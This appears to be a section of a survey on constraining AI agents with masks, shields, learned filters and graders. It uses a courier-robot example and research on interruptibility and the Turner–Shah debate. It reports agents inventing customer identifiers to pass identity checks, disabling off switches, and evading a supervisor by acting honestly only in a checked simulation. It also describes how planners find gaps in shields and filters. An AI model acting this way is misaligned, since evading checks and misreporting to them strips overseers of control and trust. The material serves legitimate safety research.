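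Advice helps agents recover from a refusal. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeat a blocked call when nobody tells them what to do instead. Without a check, the open model Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 51% of the tasks in one set of office tasks. That figure was 72% with MENTOR, 62% with AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, and 28% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge.

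*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Two small language models checked their own calls in airline and retail tasks. The check blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. In many violations, the agents invented a customer's identifier to get past an identity check. After a refusal, they finished the task at most 21% of the time. The checking also doubled or nearly tripled the text the models processed.

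These results don't count against shields in the strict sense, because after three refusals on a turn the system carried out the agent's latest proposal anyway. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, also cautions that the finding rests on one unreplicated study.

### Harmless refusals, gaps and impossible tasks

Even exact checks can refuse the wrong calls. Of Reddy and colleagues' four checks, one was right in all 161 of its refusals and produced almost all of the improvement, while another was right only 5% of the time. Ray's strict judge blocked 78% of all calls. When Kekatos and colleagues used a small language model as the planner, their check refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless run and 2.4 per run with a planted malicious instruction.

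A refusal also changes what the agent does next. Ray repeated 389 tasks with and without a judge. A strict judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five other attacks succeeded only when it was on. A more lenient judge prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. A judge's accuracy on recorded calls therefore can't show how safe the agent will be once the judge is in use.

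Checks can also miss actions that lead to a forbidden result. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the relevant rule. The agent could also grant itself the authorization that another rule required. The rules were correct, but these gaps broke the guarantee. After closing them, the researchers added a test that tries every tool that can move a record.

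The translation from ordinary language is another weak point. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. MENTOR checks its translation against test cases, but Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the translation correct. Compliance dropped when they used a weaker model to translate.

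Some tasks have no permitted solution. If the courier's only customer lives on the icy slope, a correct shield prevents the delivery. Kekatos and colleagues measured this effect with a planner that minimizes evacuation time and isn't given the rules on sharing medical records. The check refused at least one call in 308 of 400 runs. The planner found a permitted alternative in 80.5% of those and stopped in the other 60, where no permitted hospital was within reach. Without the check, it delivered the record every time, usually by breaking the rules.

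MENTOR doesn't let an agent declare a task finished while requirements remain open, so an agent with an impossible task would have to keep trying until it reached its call limit.

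## How agents get around masks and shields

A mask that always keeps the courier robot out of the fenced yard can still leave it free to do the same harm in the unmarked garden next door. The route through the garden takes 18 steps, one more than the route across the yard, so its value is about 0.58.

| Route | Value | Harmful | Marked on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the yard | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
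| Cut through the garden | 0.58 | Yes | No |
| Detour | 0.50 | No | No |

The robot crosses the yard unless a mask forbids it, in which case it takes the best remaining route, through the garden. The mask leaves the robot 0.02 worse off and moves the damage to another plot. Any penalty above 0.02 for entering the yard would have the same result, as would a shield that uses the same map. Alignment researchers call such a route the *nearest unblocked strategy*, meaning the best plan left after a ban. It may share every feature that made the banned plan bad.

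A designer who tests the mask with a small search may see only detours. If one in 10,000 of the planner's routes is an unmarked shortcut, a search of 100 routes has a 1% chance of finding one, and a search of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

### Why one ban leads to the next

The planner chose the yard because the route was short, and other routes nearby are short too. This problem recurs when the agent chooses plans by their results, there are too many similar plans for the designer to check, and the evaluator doesn't score what the ban was meant to protect.

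The problem goes away if any of these conditions is missing. A designer who bans the center square in tic-tac-toe can check the other eight and confirm that none has the same effect as playing the center. Chess has far too many positions to check, but a chess program has a complete definition of winning, so its designer doesn't need to keep adding bans. The problem remains for the courier because the town has thousands of possible shortcuts and the evaluator counts only deliveries.

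An early case comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used in the early 1980s to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, which traded places with damaged ships at the front. The organizers changed the rules to slow these exchanges, but this opened more loopholes than it closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the rest of the fleet's agility.

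If 40 shortcuts that the mask doesn't block beat the detour, the courier robot's designer has to mask all 40 before the robot will take the detour. If the designer learns of each shortcut only when the robot uses it, the robot will use all 40, and each will lead to a complaint.

### Learning a general rule from the bans

One proposed remedy is to have the agent treat each ban as an example of a broader rule. After bans on the yard, the garden and a school playground, the robot might infer that it should stay off private land, and so avoid an orchard that nobody has mentioned. The agent has to generalize even from a single ban, since a ban on the yard also applies at night and when the yard is covered in snow.

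Several rules can fit the same examples. If all three places have fences, "stay out of fenced areas" fits as well as "stay off private land", but it would let the robot enter an unfenced private orchard. If the designer adds a ban whenever someone sees the robot trespassing, "don't trespass where people can see" fits too. The agent will learn the intended rule only if that rule is simpler than these alternatives or the examples rule them out. A planner that searches for short routes will also tend to find places where the learned rule differs from the intended one, just as it tends to find errors in a learned cost.

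*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) sets language models a similar problem. It describes the layout of several small grid worlds to an agent without mentioning which actions are dangerous, and the agent has to work out the safety rules from experience.

### Banning states and effects

The grid worlds come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In one of them, an agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. Pushing the box down is quickest and earns 45 points, but leaves it in a corner where nobody can move it back. Pushing it sideways earns 43 points and is reversible.

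Banning the action "push down" would rule out harmless pushes elsewhere and still let the agent push a box sideways into some other corner. Banning every *state* in which a box is stuck covers all the ways of getting it stuck. In a grid this small, the designer can list those states, and the agent loses only two points by obeying the ban.

The courier's designer has similar options:

| What the designer bans | What the ban still allows |
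|---|---|
| Driving through the yard gate | Entering the yard through a hole in the fence |
| Being in the yard | Cutting through the garden |
| Being on private land | Throwing a parcel across the garden and breaking the plants |
| Damaging anyone's property | Harm that doesn't damage property |

A ban on states closes the gap that a ban on actions leaves, provided that the banned set includes every state in which the harm occurs and the program correctly predicts which states each action can lead to. A ban on effects can also cover harm that the robot does from a permitted place, but the program has to recognize the effect.

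Broader bans are also harder to check. A program can check exactly whether an action's name is on a list, and it can check a position on a map fairly reliably. Recognizing damage probably takes a learned model, and a larger search can exploit that model's errors. Leike and colleagues consider listing safety constraints one by one laborious and brittle, and favor a general rule against side effects. The measures proposed for that rule have the loopholes described earlier, such as offsetting.

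Alternatively, the designer can permit only approved routes. This blocks the route through the garden even if the designer never thought of it, but it also blocks every harmless shortcut that nobody has approved.

### When the agent can affect the constraint

So far the mask has been fixed, but sometimes the agent's behavior affects whether a constraint applies. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. The person only meant to protect the robot from rain, but the interruptions changed what it learned about the task.

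Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them out.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this idea to masks, shields and other overrides. Their *modified-action MDP* is an ordinary MDP with one more part, a function

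P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing overrides the agent, this equals π(a | s). A mask sets it to zero for forbidden actions and rescales the rest. If a shield turns the courier back at the yard gate, the function moves the whole probability of crossing to turning back. Because the function takes the entire policy as an input, it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would act somewhere else. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones, calls this model the closest formal description of the interruptions it considers.

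Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. With an *adversarial state incentive*, the training objective scores highest the policies that steer toward states where the override restricts the agent less, for example by disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it scores highest the policies that avoid triggering the override at the current step, for example by looking harmless to a supervisor who inspects them.

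### Objectives that respond to overrides and objectives that don't

Some training methods try out whole policies and keep the ones that earn the most. They look for the policy π with the highest

E[r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …]

where each action comes from P_A(a | π, s). The override is therefore part of what the method optimizes. If a policy earns more by reaching a state with a weaker override, it scores higher, which gives the state incentive. If it earns more because P_A treats it more leniently, it also scores higher, which gives the policy incentive.

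*Q-learning* instead learns a value for each action in each state. It looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·E[max Q(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. The equation is exactly the one that defines the best values in the same MDP without an override, and with γ below 1 it has only one solution. Q-learning therefore converges to a policy that would be best if every chosen action took place, and it has neither incentive.

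In the courier's case, Q-learning gives the road to the yard gate a value of 0.6 because crossing is the best action at the gate. The value stays at 0.6 even if a shield turns the robot back on almost every trip.

The proof that Q-learning reaches this solution assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If a shield always blocks crossing, the agent never tries it, so the proof doesn't apply. Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by letting interruptions fail during training with a probability that shrinks toward zero.

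A third method, *Sarsa*, replaces the maximum with the value of a single next action. In an ordinary MDP, the action the agent chooses is also the one that takes place, but an override can make them differ. If Sarsa uses the action the agent chose, it ignores the override, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that took place, the road to the gate gets a value of 0.4, because the robot has to turn back there. This second version accounts for later overrides but not the one at the current step, so it has the state incentive without the policy incentive.

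Both versions of Sarsa learn about the policy they are following, yet they respond differently to overrides. This is evidence against Leike and colleagues' suggestion that the response depends on whether a method learns about the policy it is following or a different one.

Langlois and Everitt also use causal diagrams to identify these incentives. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) redraw the diagram because the original could suggest that the agent observes the override before it acts. They also doubt that such diagrams are reliable in general, because people can interpret the same diagram differently and reach different conclusions. The argument from the equations doesn't depend on the diagrams.

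### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms on two of Leike and colleagues' grid worlds. In the off-switch world, the direct path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode. A button off the path disables the tile. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The direct path takes 8 steps and scores 42 if the tile doesn't stop the agent. A stopped agent scores −100, so the direct path averages −29. The path via the button takes 12 steps and scores 38. Pressing the button therefore earns 67 more points on average, although the designer wants the agent to leave it alone.

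In the whisky world, the agent can pick up a small bonus by walking through a bottle of whisky, after which most of its actions are random. Langlois and Everitt treat this randomness as an override too. Here the designer wants the agent to anticipate the override and walk around the bottle.

They also built a test of the policy incentive. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and in either it can do the work honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The real task gives 2 points for honest work and 3 for the exploit, while the simulated one gives 0 and 1. If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy uses the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. One time in ten, the agent gets the task it didn't choose. An agent that always chose the real task and worked honestly would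 average 1.8 points.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | Average reward in the supervisor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the chosen action | No | Yes | −2.6 |
| Sarsa with the action that took place | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy (compares whole policies) | Yes | No | 2.7 |

The learned policies explain the averages in the last column. The evolution strategy learned to do the task without the exploit in the simulation and to use the exploit in the real task. Q-learning tried the exploit in both, so the supervisor kept aborting its real task. The version of Sarsa that updates on the executed action chose the simulated task, where nobody checked it.

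No algorithm behaved as intended in both grid worlds. An algorithm that ignores overrides leaves the off switch alone, but it also fails to protect itself from damage and can keep choosing a plan that never works. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning is preferable in the supervisor test because its failures make the flaw in the reward obvious. But a developer who compared the four algorithms only by reward would pick the evolution strategy, which brings back the incentive to avoid overrides.

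The designer can sometimes get the right behavior in both worlds by changing what the program records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, drunkenness counts as part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. This works only if the override depends only on the current state and what the policy would do there.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these worlds to four language models without explaining the goals. All four did well in the whisky world. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the safety measure, close to the 42 points for the direct path. But its reasoning showed it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the tile stopped it, concluded it had picked the item up. Çağatan and Zhao call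 the high score accidental. A model that understood the tile might behave differently.

### Planners that model the shield

How a planner responds to an override depends on whether its world model includes the override. Suppose a shield turns the courier back at the yard gate but does nothing at the side entrance, where it gets no position signal. Crossing the yard from there is worth 0.55.

| The planner's world model | If the shield works at both entrances | If it fails at the side entrance |
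|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the shield | Drives to the gate, turns back, repeats | Drives to the gate, turns back, repeats |
| Includes the shield as it really works | Takes the detour | Crosses from the side entrance |
| Treats crossing as impossible everywhere | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |

If the planner's model leaves out the shield, the planner behaves like Q-learning. It expects 0.6 from the gate and gains nothing by looking for a weakness in the shield, but it never delivers the parcel. It could still use the side entrance by accident, for example if roadworks closed the road to the gate.

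If the model represents the shield accurately, the planner behaves like a method that maximizes reward over whole policies. This helps when the shield is perfect, because the robot stops wasting trips, as it does with a mask at every step. But if the shield is imperfect, the planner can earn more reward by using the side entrance, and a larger search is more likely to find it.

The third design avoids both problems by giving the planner the rule without the shield's defects. The search treats crossing as unavailable even where the shield couldn't prevent it, and the shield remains as a backup. This design doesn't help with the garden, because the rule itself has that gap.

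A learned world model may include the shield without anyone intending it. Suppose the robot chooses to cross at the gate and the shield turns it back. If the training data record the action the robot chose, the model learns that trying to cross at the gate leads back to the road. With enough data, it can also learn that trying to cross at the side entrance works. If the data instead record the action the robot carried out, the model learns only what happens when the robot turns back.

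Orseau and Armstrong give a worked example of a planner that avoids interruptions. An agent can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one place, or 1 per step by moving between two places. At the second place, a person interrupts it at least half the time, and it earns nothing for that step. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8 if there are no interruptions. A planner that accounts for the interruptions values moving at no more than 1.75, so it never goes where the person can interrupt it.

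Orseau and Armstrong also prove that a very general planner can be safely interruptible. The planner keeps a list of possible models of its environment, follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and occasionally explores. Interruptions change the agent's actions but not the environment, so no model on the list needs to include them. The proof covers deterministic environments that a computer could simulate, but the planner is too general for any computer to run. They leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, which an agent should prepare for without resisting.

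A planner, like a policy, may have an incentive to get around a shield if it writes the plan description that the shield reads. A search that predicts which descriptions will pass will favor those, and they may not be the most accurate. A check that observes the action directly gives the search less to exploit.

### Evidence from learned filters and tool-using agents

Even an agent without a world model can find a weakness in a filter by repeating whatever earns more reward. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained filters to imitate a person who blocked disastrous actions in three video games. In two of the games, the filters stopped every disaster. In the third, the agent eventually learned to get past an early version of the filter, and disasters became almost as common as with no filter. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training data and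 retrained the filter, the disaster rate fell by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

In the third game, the forbidden outcome could raise the agent's score and was also more varied than in the other two, so the experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed. In one of the simpler games, the filter still worked against an agent that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for causing the forbidden outcome. This suggests that a learned filter can withstand an agent with a reason to defeat it, if the forbidden outcome is easy to recognize.

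Agents did worse with penalties and no filter. They received a large penalty for each disaster but kept causing disasters in all three games. In one game, Saunders and colleagues found that the agent sometimes forgot what it had learned about the penalty as it continued to learn.

Better filters are possible. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) found that a filter in a model-based system predicted a person's interventions about 20% more accurately on average than one in a system without a model. The model-based system's filter missed no bad actions at three of the four training set sizes tested. But both results come from held-out examples, and an agent rewarded for getting past a filter may find cases that such a test set doesn't contain.

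Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completions in Sah and colleagues' experiment with tool-using agents to agents finding other unsafe routes. But the check in that system stopped blocking an action after three refusals, so some of the unsafe completions may be actions that it eventually let through. The low rate alone doesn't show how often agents found a new route. Ray's paired runs are more direct evidence that a check can change which violations occur, but they don't show that the agents were looking for a way around the check.

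## The case for keeping values in how plans are generated

Without its masks and shields, the courier robot's search would select plans that trespass. In *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, Alex Turner (2022) argues against building agents that need such restraints. He objects to agents that aim for a high score from an evaluator, and would prefer agents whose values influence which plans they think of.

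### An agent that aims at its grade

In Turner's example, an AI is supposed to make diamonds. Its *actor* proposes plans, and its *grader* (his word for an evaluator) estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. Suppose training succeeds completely, so the actor's only goal is a high grade. A plan that makes many diamonds may get one, but so may a plan that makes none if the grader badly overrates it. The actor has no reason to prefer the first plan, so it has reason to exploit any flaw in the grader that raises the grade.

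Turner thinks calling the grade an imperfect proxy for diamonds understates the problem. He imagines two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An AI that aims at evaluations would not, because it never valued diamonds.

The argument concerns what a trained agent pursues, and it allows developers to use grades in training. Rewarding a robot whenever it touches a diamond doesn't necessarily make it pursue rewards. The argument also applies when the actor doesn't tamper with anything. If the grade is the rating Albert Einstein would have given a plan after thinking about it for a while, nobody can tamper with his judgment now, but an actor could still look for plans that would have misled him.

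Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that this holds even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

### Planning without maximizing an evaluation

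Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing what she would *evaluate* as working hard, or she could make him care about working hard. Turner calls the first boy evaluation-child and the second value-child. If the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously favors plans that involve the teacher, evaluation-child will start spending time near the gym, while value-child has no reason to.

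In Turner's story, value-child still plans. His friends are discussing a video game before school, and he predicts that he will daydream about it in math class. He traces the daydreaming to the conversation, and leaves the conversation by asking one of them about a homework problem. He uses a model of the world and chooses an action for its consequences, but he doesn't search for the plan he would rate highest. His good opinion of the plan is a side effect of planning to work hard.

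Someone who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best is also not maximizing an evaluation in Turner's sense. By his test, an agent is doing so if it would want to be given the highest-rated of all possible plans in order to carry it out. Evaluation-child would want this, while value-child might be curious about the plan but wouldn't commit himself to it. The courier's search program, as described so far, would carry out the plan immediately.

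Turner concludes that an agent's values don't have to withstand a search over all plans. He defines values as influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. These influences direct the search, but the agent isn't looking for whatever would activate them most strongly, so they can have flaws that never matter. For example, he expects that his life would turn out much the same if he had a value that took over all his decisions when he saw a particular QR code and otherwise did nothing.

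But value-child also needs some way to avoid plans that would fool him. Vivek Hebbar, who took part in the discussion of the essay, suggested that an agent can do this by treating "search widely and take the top-scored plan" as a plan and evaluating it like any other. An agent that understands its own errors will predict that such a search would find a plan it badly overrates, so it will decide against searching that way.

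The courier's learned cost network has a standard error of 0.2, so a search of 1,000 crossings would almost certainly lead it to choose a crossing over the detour. That crossing is really worth 0.4 after the penalty, while the detour is worth 0.5. If the courier knew the size of its errors and the typical penalty for a crossing, it could calculate that searching would leave it about 0.1 worse off, and take the detour without searching. If it believed its standard error was only 0.05, it would expect no crossing to look better than the detour and would see no danger in searching.

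The protection therefore depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own errors. Bakshi and Bose's calibrated temperature works on a similar principle, but the designer measures the errors and sets the limit. It also worked badly when unreliable rankings made the scorer look more accurate than it was.

Turner accepts that value-child can make serious mistakes. He agreed that one example from a correspondent who goes by tailcalled could happen, in which the boy reads about neurosurgery, decides that an operation would make him more hardworking, and dies after asking a friend to perform it. But he argues that value-child would make such errors by accident, whereas evaluation-child looks for them.

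### Fewer plans, chosen by what?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed criticism in the discussion. He accepted that an agent may exploit its evaluator, but doubted that Turner's alternative avoids the underlying problem, because any useful AI has to select its plans strongly for something, and that selection can go wrong wherever it happens.

Shah argued that considering only two or three plans doesn't help by itself, because something had to select those plans from all the possible ones. If the courier considers three crossings at random, there is about a 2% chance that one of them looks better than the detour. But if its plan generator has learned from earlier searches, as AlphaZero's prior does, and proposes the crossing that came out best among 1,000, the courier considers only that crossing and has a 99.8% chance of taking it. A designer who counts simulations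 won't see the earlier search, because its result is already built into the generator.

Shah considered several ways the generator might be safe. It could propose only plans similar to ones people have already tried, which he thought would help until people wanted really new plans. It could draw from a safe subset of plans, but then someone has to define the subset and explain why the plans will come from it. Or the plans might not be strongly selected, in which case the system probably isn't very capable.

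Turner's sketch of a diamond-making planner shows how much depends on the generator. The planner starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a learned model to generate five modifications. It accepts a modification if the predicted consequences score higher on its diamond value than those of the current plan, and continues until it finds no more improvements. Shah pointed out that this looks like an ordinary search for plans that score well. Turner replied that a generator shaped by caring about diamonds would be unlikely to produce plans that attack the agent's own judgment, while one shaped by caring about grades might well do so.

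Shah then imagined replacing the generator with a direct search for the plan with the highest diamond score. He agreed that this would make plans that fool the evaluator more likely, but attributed the change to the different mix of plans the planner considers. The evaluator is the same in both versions. Maze experiments by Liu and colleagues support Shah's emphasis on which plans are considered. A planner that made a few small adjustments to learned proposals did much better than a long search with the same kind of world model.

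### Wrong values and wrong graders

Shah's second objection is that value-child's mother might accidentally produce "almost-value-child", who values difficult challenges, enrolls in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Turner proposed training the diamond AI by rewarding a pretrained model for collecting diamonds. Shah replied that a developer might mistakenly reward it for showing the camera a picture of diamonds. The AI could then come to value pictures of diamonds, or it could value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually fill the universe with quartz.

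Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. A person who loves diamonds will still make some if one of the many influences that make up that love is weakened. Shah agreed, but said he meant a different kind of error, in which a value is directed at the wrong object. Such a value is dangerous because it directs the search, and Turner himself had said that values do the optimizing.

Charles Foster and Adam Shimi defended Turner by counting the things that have to go right in each design. Foster argued that an agent that aims at diamonds only needs its decisions to depend on whether a plan makes diamonds. An agent that aims at grades has to aim at the intended grader, and that grader also has to withstand anything the agent can think of. Either design can fail to produce the intended aim, but only the second also needs a robust grader.

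Shah doubted that the second requirement adds much. To give an agent the right values, a developer has to judge its plans accurately during training, or the training will reward the wrong ones. A developer who can judge plans that accurately already has most of what a robust grader needs. Shah called this argument loose and acknowledged that judging plans 80% as well as possible might be enough to instill a value, while a grader under attack might need more than 99%.

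The argument depends largely on the size of that difference. In the courier's case, a grader that judges each random crossing correctly 99.4% of the time is almost certain to let at least one through when the search compares 1,000. It is much less clear whether training examples that are 99.4% correct would instill respect for other people's land. That probably depends on whether the errors are scattered or follow a pattern, such as approving every crossing that nobody sees. A learner might average out scattered errors but could learn a pattern as part of the value.

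Foster thought the best solution to both problems was to understand why a model makes its decisions. Developers could then reinforce only the right reasons during training, and during use they could see whether a plan scored well because it fooled the grader. He and Shah ended fairly close together, though Foster still found direct values more promising on balance and agreed this wasn't obvious. Shah saw an advantage in graders when people don't yet know what they want. A grader can score plans higher if they help people find out, and changing the grader changes the agent's behavior without retraining.

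### Will capable agents search anyway?

Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, raised the concern that a developer whose AI avoids exhaustive search may lose to a competitor whose AI doesn't. Turner thinks exhaustive search is the disadvantage, because an agent that searches every plan has to spend effort defending its evaluator against the misleading plans it finds. An agent that decides what to think about can skip those parts of the search and still consider just as many sensible plans.

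This answer is persuasive only if the agent can recognize the bad regions with little computation. The courier could skip all crossings if it knew its cost estimates were unreliable there. But if its errors were spread across every kind of route, it could avoid them only by searching less everywhere, and it would miss some good routes.

Dai also observed that people who search more widely find more good ideas but run a greater risk of adopting a terrible one. He saw two remedies, searching more carefully and improving one's judgment, and asked when such a person becomes the kind of agent Turner warns about. Turner replied that the number of plans considered doesn't determine this, because a wide search can still serve some goal other than a high evaluation. This distinguishes the agents by their goals, but it doesn't show that a wide search is safe. If two planners each choose the highest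 of the same 1,000 noisy estimates, they pick the same overrated plan, even if only one has a high score as its goal.

### When search serves a rule

The argument depends on whether the agent's search undermines a rule or supports it. A longer search weakened the courier's original habit, so putting a rule in the generator is not enough. In Turner's proposal, the same values influence which plans the agent thinks of, how it judges them and how long it searches.

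If all three agree with the rule, more search should improve compliance. But the courier's learned cost network is accurate only on average. Searching with its estimates helps the courier follow the rule at most crossings, but not at the few whose cost the network greatly underestimates. As the search grows, the choice of plan comes to depend on those few crossings. More search can therefore turn a plan that follows the rule into one that breaks it, even though the agent's goal hasn't changed.

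Shah made a related point about where to draw the boundary of the system. The parts of an agent that values the wrong thing may work together perfectly, but the agent still conflicts with the people who built it, because it looks for plans that are good by its values, including plans that are bad by theirs.

### Which constraints the argument reaches

Turner's argument applies most directly to learned graders, including reward models, safety critics and language models that judge tool calls. Each can misjudge some plans, and an agent that aims for a favorable rating gains from finding plans that are rated too highly. Turner thinks adding more graders doesn't change that. When another participant asked why designers couldn't describe the misleading plans and forbid them, Turner replied that a plan built to fool the grader would be built to fool that description too, especially if people could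 check the agent's plans but couldn't have come up with them.

An exact mask has nothing of this kind for the search to exploit. Turner concedes this for a grader that only lists a few approved plans, since checking a list involves no judgment that the search could exploit. He also expects the problem to be fairly mild when the agent has very few actions. The courier's shield on the nine-square grid is exact in the same sense, as long as its model is complete.

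But an exact shield doesn't prevent harms outside its specification, such as cutting through the unmarked garden. A robot that valued other people's land would avoid the garden too, provided it had learned that value and not something narrower, such as avoiding fences. Turner's proposal could therefore prevent harms that nobody can list in advance, which a mask can't do, but it lacks the mask's guarantee.

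Foster raised a different concern about external restraints, with interpretability checks in mind. Keeping the restraint working isn't one of the agent's goals, so people have to maintain it, and the system is safe only while they succeed. Similarly, if a shield fails at the side entrance, a robot whose only goal is to make deliveries will cross there once its planner finds the opening, while a robot that also values the owner's land has a reason to stay out. A designer can use both approaches by putting an exact shield around an agent trained to respect the rule.
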